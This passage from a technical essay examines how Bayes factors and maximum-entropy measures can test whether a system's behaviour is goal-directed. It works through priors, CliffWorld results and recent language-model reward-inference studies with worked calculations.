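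For the Bayes factor, the result matters less than it may seem. The test assumes a softmax or ε-greedy planner, which rules out planners that ignore the reward or pursue its opposite. It also asks whether there is a goal, not which one. In the corridor, where the candidate goals were cells 5 and 1, three moves to the right gave a Bayes factor of 2.92 with an ordinary ε-greedy planner. Now suppose the observer gives equal weight to an inverted planner, which takes the worst action with probability 0.9. The average likelihood is

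$$\frac{0.729 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.729}{4} = 0.365$$

The Bayes factor is still 2.92, but the observer has learned nothing about the goal, because both goals now fit the moves equally well. The reward prior also no longer affects the factor. With both planners, it stays at 2.92 when the weight on cell 5 is raised to 0.9, whereas with the ordinary planner alone it rose to 5.25.

Including a planner that ignores the reward in the reward-driven hypothesis is more damaging, because a system with no goal can then count as goal-directed. Fixing the planner still allows the reward for doing what $\pi$ does. Under a description-length prior, that reward gives any behaviour with a short description, such as always moving right, a large Bayes factor against random choice if the record is long enough.

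The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The complexity of human biases doesn't show that the reasonable explanation is longer than the peculiar ones. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might combine their real goals with their real biases. The peculiar pairs would then have to contain that program plus a few extra bits, making the reasonable explanation the shortest. Its advantage could still be slight. Being five bits shorter would make it only 32 times as probable in advance, and a change of programming language could reverse that advantage.

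Penalising running time doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner in the first pair, which ignores the reward, runs as fast as the policy itself. The other two pairs are also fast if the planner can read the reward's program, recognise that it contains $\pi$, and run $\pi$ directly. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the first pair, which has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the other two.

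Kosoy, by contrast, thinks behaviour can reveal a utility function. She proposes inferring the one that gives the policy its high score, and the reward for copying $\pi$ cannot give it that score. She conjectured that this utility function would be essentially unique for a policy that is optimal in AIXI's sense, but a later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Her approach also excludes the inverted planner by assumption, because it credits a policy only for achieving high utility. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as rational that we cannot get from observations alone. They think a few simple assumptions of this kind might be enough to infer the rest from data.

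## Reporting the evidence without relying on one prior

Two observers who disagree about the width of the prior, the list of goals or the description language can draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. Without settling the disagreement, they can report the largest Bayes factor that any prior could give, show how the Bayes factor changes with the prior, or use part of the behaviour to set the prior and the rest to test for a goal. Figures in this section without a named source are original calculations.

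### The most that any prior could give

An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. The marginal likelihood is an average over rewards, so whatever prior the observer chooses,

$$BF \;\le\; \max_R \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid \text{random})}$$

In the two-action example, the first action was chosen 15 times out of 20, and this ratio was 13.7, with a best-fitting reward difference of $d = \ln 3$. Strong evidence of a goal would take a Bayes factor above 20, so no prior on $d$ can make this record strong evidence. Only a prior with all its weight on $\ln 3$ reaches 13.7, and nobody would have picked that value without seeing the record.

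Mild restrictions on the prior lower the limit. If the prior treats the two actions alike, it puts half its weight on differences with the wrong sign, and the limit falls to 6.8. For normal priors centred on zero, the limit is about 3.8, whatever their width.

The limit is most useful when it is low. If the system takes the first action 11 times in 20, no reward prior can give a Bayes factor above 1.1 in favour of a goal, so the observers can agree that the record barely supports one. A high limit is much less informative, because the reward that fits best may have been very improbable under the prior. The limit also doesn't restrict how strongly the record can count against a goal.

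### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* builds a complete measure from the best fit. It starts with a utility function, which plays the role of the reward. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, it finds the policy that achieves exactly that much with the highest entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable choices are. These policies model what a goal-directed system of limited competence would do. The method then picks the one that best predicts the observed system and compares its predictions with those of random choice.

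In a Markov decision process, the candidate policies follow a version of softmax choice in which the system also values keeping its later choices random. They differ only in the rationality parameter $\beta$, so the score of a policy $\pi$ for a utility function $U$ is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right)\right]$$

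where $k$ is the number of actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Finding the best $\beta$ is straightforward. If the observed system earns more utility than $\pi_\beta$ does, the algorithm raises $\beta$, and if it earns less, the algorithm lowers it. Predictive accuracy is a concave function of $\beta$, so these steps lead to the overall maximum.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A softmax policy with $\beta = \ln 2$ also gives the cheese probability 0.8, so it is the best fit. Its average log probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $-0.69$ for random choice. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats.

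Summing the score over repeated choices gives the log of the best-fitting likelihood ratio. If the mouse finds the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, the ratio is $e^{20 \times 0.193} \approx 47$. For 15 successes in 20, the score is 0.131 nats per trial, which again gives the limit of 13.7.

Multiplying the utility by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, the mouse would score 0.17 for the original utility and −0.13 for twice that utility, so a change of units would make it look worse than random. The measure avoids the problem of prior width, but only by setting the strength of the goal after the behaviour is observed.

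Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. The paper suggests giving such a mouse a negative score if an observer wants to distinguish avoidance from pursuit.

Random choice scores 0, and a system can't score above 0 for something it has no influence over. The maximum is the sum of $\ln k$ over all decisions, where $k$ is the number of actions available at each one. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. For one choice between two actions, the maximum is 0.69. More decisions raise the maximum because they give the system more chances to show a goal.

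When an observer has recorded trajectories but not the policy, the paper replaces the expectation with an average over those trajectories and describes the result as unbiased. The estimate is unbiased for a fixed $\beta$, but fitting $\beta$ to the same trajectories biases the score upward. A mouse that chooses at random should score 0, but over 20 recorded choices it would score about 0.026 nats per choice on average.

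### Searching for an unknown utility

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the measure takes the highest score over a class of possible functions. The class can contain every function of some target variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. This variable has two values, so only three cases matter: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it, or is indifferent.

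A theorem in the paper applies when a system can affect one target only through another. For example, if the system can influence next week only through tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. An observer who suspects a distant goal can therefore look for evidence in the near future, although a high score there won't identify the system's ultimate goal.

The paper tested both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it an extra square up. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The algorithm searched for an unknown utility by training a small neural network that assigned a value to each state. The scores below are in nats.

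| Policy | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal region of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |

A larger goal region generally lowers the score for the true reward, because more policies do well on an easy task. The score for the best utility found stays high, because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does.

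In the first row, the network reached only 34.3, although a class that includes the true reward should score at least 37.8. Training a neural network can stop at a suboptimal solution, so the result is only a lower bound on the measure. It can't be used as an upper limit for the Bayes factor, because a utility that the search missed may fit better.

For the ε-greedy policies at ε = 0.1, the fitted utility scores 23.7 nats higher than the true reward, a likelihood ratio of about 20 billion. One likely reason is that an ε-greedy agent is as likely to step towards the cliff as to make a harmless mistake, whereas the measure gives serious mistakes a low probability. The network can then improve the fit by lowering the penalty for falling off the cliff. A high score may therefore come from a utility that compensates for the measure's incorrect model of mistakes.

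### When the best fit proves too much

The best-fitting likelihood ratio is weaker evidence of a goal when the rewards have more free parameters. Suppose a system makes 20 random two-way choices in each of ten states, and the observer fits a separate reward difference to each state. The natural logarithm of the best-fitting ratio averages about 5.1, which corresponds to about 170 to 1 in favour of a goal. If the observer instead averages over a normal prior of width 1 for each difference, such records typically favour random choice by roughly 100 to 1.

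Rewards on the system's own actions are the extreme case, because they can make any deterministic policy optimal. With ten states, four actions and one decision per state, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score of $10 \ln 4 \approx 13.9$ nats, even one chosen at random. Averaging over rewards prevents this, because the Bayes factors must then average 1 across policies.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges the problem, with the example that a language model would trivially score high for pursuing the text it writes. The paper proposes measuring goals only over variables that exclude the system's actions, such as states of the environment. It also mentions penalising complex utilities. Either way, the observer has to decide in advance which rewards to take seriously, as when choosing a prior.

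The choice of variables can also make a score too low. A system may look aimless if its goal involves something the observer didn't measure. The score can also change if the observer records a fine-grained outcome instead of a yes or no. It depends, too, on the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads to different parts of the environment.

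### Drawing the Bayes factor as a curve

An observer can also keep the average and show how it depends on the prior. Datta and colleagues recommend Bayes factor functions, which give a Bayes factor for every value of a setting $\psi$ in the prior:

$$\psi \;\mapsto\; BF(D \mid \psi)$$

The prior's setting should have a meaning that readers can judge. One choice is the effect size (the mean divided by the standard deviation of the data) at which the prior peaks. In one example, 100 measurements have a mean one standard error from zero. The data favour "no effect" by more than 2.7 to 1 if the prior peaks at an effect size above 0.12, by more than 20 to 1 above 0.32, and by more than about 150 to 1 above 0.50. The data are therefore strong evidence against large effects but only weak evidence against small ones. As the peak moves towards zero, the Bayes factor approaches 1, as it did for very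 narrow priors in the two-action example.

When testing for goal-directed behaviour, a natural setting of the prior to vary is how often a typical goal-directed system would take its preferred action. The next table uses the non-local $d^2$ prior from earlier, with its two peaks at a different strength of preference in each row.

| Preference at the prior's peaks | First action 10 times in 20 | 15 times in 20 | 20 times in 20 |
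|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 3.1 | 79 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 4.8 | 12,500 |
| 90% | 0.022 | 1.9 | 136,000 |
| 95% | 0.0098 | 0.97 | 238,000 |
| 99% | 0.0027 | 0.30 | 386,000 |

Every Bayes factor on the curve is below 1 for an even split and far above 1 for a perfectly consistent record, so observers who disagree about how strong goals usually are will still agree on the direction of the evidence in both cases. For a record of 15 out of 20, the curve crosses 1 when the prior's peaks are at about 95%. This record supports a goal if the observer expected moderate preferences, and random choice if they expected near-perfect consistency. The 95% figure describes the prior and is not an estimate of the system's preference.

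A reader with views about the setting can reduce the curve to a single number by taking a weighted average of its values, which equals the Bayes factor under the corresponding mixture of priors. A weighted average lies within the range of the values it combines, so every mixture of the five priors in the table gives a Bayes factor between 0.30 and 4.8 for 15 out of 20. If the curve is above 1 throughout the range a reader considers plausible, no weighting within that range can reverse the direction of the evidence.

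Quoting only the highest point would be misleading. Choosing the peak at 75% because it gives 4.8 fits the prior to the record, which is a milder version of using the best-fitting reward. The observer should say which part of the curve is plausible before seeing the behaviour.

The curve also covers only one family of priors. Datta and colleagues consider a t-test comparing two groups of 15 people, with $t = 3.05$. With their recommended prior, the Bayes factor reaches 24.1 when that prior peaks at an effect size of 0.68. With a widely used alternative based on the Cauchy distribution, it stays below 10 at every scale. Readers who see only one curve might mistake the effect of the prior's scale for the full effect of the prior.

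With more than one uncertain setting, the Bayes factor would have to be plotted as a surface instead of a curve. *Bayes Factor Functions for Testing Partial Correlation Coefficients* (Datta, 2025) compares Bayes factor functions with an earlier proposal that treats the Bayes factor as a function of the prior's settings in general. Bayes factor functions avoid much of the complication by using a test statistic in place of the full data, so the observer needs no priors on side quantities such as the variance. This shortcut is harder to apply to goals. In the two-action example, reward size and $\beta$ can share one axis because only their product matters, but in a larger environment the discount factor and the number of candidate goals would each need a separate axis.

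Curves from separate records can't simply be multiplied, as Datta and colleagues warn for repeated experiments. Suppose a system takes the first action ten times on Monday and the second action ten times on Tuesday. With a normal prior of width 1, each day gives a Bayes factor of about 30 in favour of a goal, and the product is about 880. But if the hypothesis is one lasting preference, the two days form a single record split 10 to 10, with a Bayes factor of 0.41. Multiplying the two daily factors is correct only if the system draws a new goal each day.

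### Letting early behaviour set the prior

The observer can instead use the first part of the record to learn which rewards are plausible, and test the goal only on the rest. If $D_0$ is the early behaviour and $D$ the whole record, this gives

$$BF(\text{later} \mid \text{early}) = \frac{BF(D)}{BF(D_0)}$$

Any constant that multiplies both Bayes factors cancels, including the arbitrary one that comes with a prior of unlimited width. In the two-action example, suppose the system takes the first action $k$ times in $n$ choices, including $k_0$ of the first $n_0$. With a flat prior on all values of $d$, the result is

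$$BF = 2^{\,n-n_0}\,\frac{B(k,\,n-k)}{B(k_0,\,n_0-k_0)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function that appeared in the calculation of prior width. For 15 first actions in 20 choices, the result depends on the first four. The middle column shows how often each split would occur if the 20 choices came in random order.

| First four choices (first action to second) | Share of orderings | Bayes factor for the other 16 |
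|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 28% | undefined |
| 3 to 1 | 47% | 3.4 |
| 2 to 2 | 22% | 6.8 |
| 1 to 3 | 3% | 3.4 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.1% | undefined |

The early choices act as a prior on how often the system takes the first action. After a 3 to 1 split, the observer expects the first action about 75% of the time, and the system takes it in 12 of the remaining 16 choices. After a 2 to 2 split, the observer considers both actions equally likely, but the system takes the first action in 13 of the remaining 16 choices, which is further from an even split. The results differ by a factor of two only because of the order of the choices, which carries no information about $d$ under either hypothesis.

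A shorter training period removes this dependence. If the observer trains on one choice of each action, the Bayes factor for the other 18 choices is 4.5 wherever those two choices occur in the record. The resulting prior is uniform on the probability of the first action. This is reasonable, but the observer could have chosen that prior directly and kept the two choices as evidence.

When the first four choices agree, they put no upper limit on the size of $d$. The flat prior still has infinite total weight after training, so the Bayes factor cannot be calculated. A very wide normal prior would produce a number, but that number would again depend on the prior's width. If all four training choices are the first action, the remaining choices favour randomness by about 110 to 1 with $\tau = 100$ and by about 1,100 to 1 with $\tau = 1{,}000$.

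Waiting for the first exception would solve the problem for some records, but not for one in which the system takes the same action all 20 times, which is the strongest evidence of a goal. The method is also hard to use in large environments, because the observer would need to see at least two different actions in each state whose rewards vary independently.

Using the first few moves to set the prior works much better for a list of separate goals. Suppose one goal on the list gives each observed move a probability of 0.9, while every other goal and random choice give it 0.25. The table compares the ordinary Bayes factor for 20 moves with one that uses the first ten to set the prior.

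| Candidate goals | All 20 moves | Last 10, after training on the first 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 billion | 366,000 |
| 1,000 | 130 million | 365,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 134,000 | 98,000 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 goals divides the ordinary Bayes factor by 100 but hardly changes the trained one. The ten training moves are enough to identify the goal on either list, so the penalty for the longer list applies to those moves, which the trained Bayes factor excludes. With a million goals, the first ten moves leave real doubt about which goal is right, so the length of the list affects the trained Bayes factor too.

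After training, the Bayes factor also measures something different: whether a goal inferred from early behaviour predicts later behaviour. It does not count how surprising the early behaviour was. A system that pursued one goal for ten moves and another for the next ten could fail this test, even though it had a goal at every move.

### What language-model studies report

The same checks would suit recent studies that infer a language model's goal or assign it one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to recover a model's training reward from the text it wrote. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) gave a model a goal and measured how well the model pursued it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, fitted a reward to a model's moves.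 None reports a Bayes factor for goal pursuit.

| Study | Reward | Prior or penalty | Random baseline | Check on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bou and colleagues | Weighted sum of text features | Normal prior centred on zero | No, compares with the model before training | Varies the number of training rounds, not the width |
| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* | Assigned goal, none inferred | None | Only for plans decoded from activations | Not applicable |
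| Okcu and colleagues | Weighted sum of activations | Penalty on large weights | Not for the fitted reward | Varies β, not the penalty |

Bou and colleagues worked with models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained copies to avoid toxic text, using the score of a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the right answer. They then paired each trained copy's text with the original model's text for the same prompt. For each pair, the probability that the trained copy's text is the preferred one is

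$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi}}$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the texts' features, $\theta$ contains the reward weights and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The inferred reward ranked the pair correctly about 75% of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. In a further test, the researchers retrained the original model on the inferred reward, which reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

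This setup closely resembles the two-action example. If all the weights are zero, each text in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, so the prior is centred on random preference. Its width matters only in combination with $\alpha$. The study gives the width only as a symbol.

A Bayes factor would have taken little extra work. The fitting method maximises the evidence lower bound, which can't exceed the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. For $N$ pairs, adding $N \ln 2$ to this bound would give a lower bound on the logarithm of the Bayes factor against random preference. Repeating the fit with several widths would have shown how the result depends on the width. Even so, a high value would show only that training had changed the text in a consistent direction, which would also be true of a model trained to write shorter sentences.

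The researchers also divided the data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the prior for the next. They report that five rounds left far less uncertainty about the reward than a single round, with similar accuracy. When they retrained a model on the reward from the first round alone, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", but this stopped from the second round onwards. Exact Bayesian updating, however, gives the same answer whether the data are used all at once or in five parts. If the single-round comparison used the same pairs, the extra certainty came from the approximation, not the evidence.

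The February study has no reward prior because the researchers told the model, GPT-OSS-20B, which square to reach. They scored each move by whether it was optimal for that goal. Accuracy fell from 97.3% on 7 by 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. It was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in mazes without loops.

These percentages count as evidence only when compared with a random baseline. In a maze without loops, only one of the four moves is optimal, so random choice would be right 25% of the time. If mistakes are spread evenly over the other moves, an accuracy of 66.6% gives 0.38 nats of evidence per move, and about eight moves are strong evidence for the assigned goal. In an open grid, two moves are often equally good. A perfect move then gives only 0.69 nats, so the gap in evidence between open grids and mazes is smaller than the accuracies suggest. An observer who didn't know the target and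 considered 100 squares equally likely would need up to 12 more moves in the maze to offset the larger number of possible targets.

The researchers also checked each wrong move against the rough map of the grid they had decoded from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. A test that treats these mistakes as random would understate the evidence for a goal, but an observer who relies on the decoded map has to trust the decoder.

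Okcu and colleagues used the same model in a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. They defined the value of each state as a weighted sum of the model's activations in that state, and assumed that the model chose among the states one move away by softmax with $\beta = 1$. They fitted the weights to the model's moves. In held-out states, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning.

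Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time, so the first result is only slightly better than chance. Always guessing the most common move might do even better, since the model strongly favoured some moves when it didn't reason. In a separate test in a four-room grid, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0% when the researchers replaced the model's moves with a perfect planner's. The activations therefore contain enough information to describe the assigned goal, but the values fitted to the model's own moves predict those moves poorly.

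Leaving some states out of the fit was essential. The grid has only 142 possible states and the activations supply thousands of features, so a weighted sum could fit almost any consistent behaviour in the fitted states. The penalty on large weights limits this freedom. It is equivalent to selecting the most probable reward under a normal prior centred on zero, and a stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower prior. The study doesn't report the strength of the penalty.

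The study's main result is that what it calls the belief-action gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. The gap is the value a move loses compared with the best move, given the model's decoded beliefs about where it is. It is measured in units of the fitted reward, and the researchers fitted separate rewards before and after reasoning, so its size could depend on the penalty. They repeated the analysis with several values of $\beta$, and the gap fell each time. If they kept the penalty fixed, this was also a partial check on the prior, because a larger $\beta$ then has the same effect on predicted moves as a wider prior.

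Readers can't convert accuracy on new states into a Bayes factor, because accuracy doesn't reflect how confident each prediction was. If the researchers also reported the average log probability of the model's moves, readers could subtract the value for random choice, $\ln\frac{1}{4}$ per move. The difference would be close to a Bayes factor that uses some states to set the prior and the others to test for a goal.
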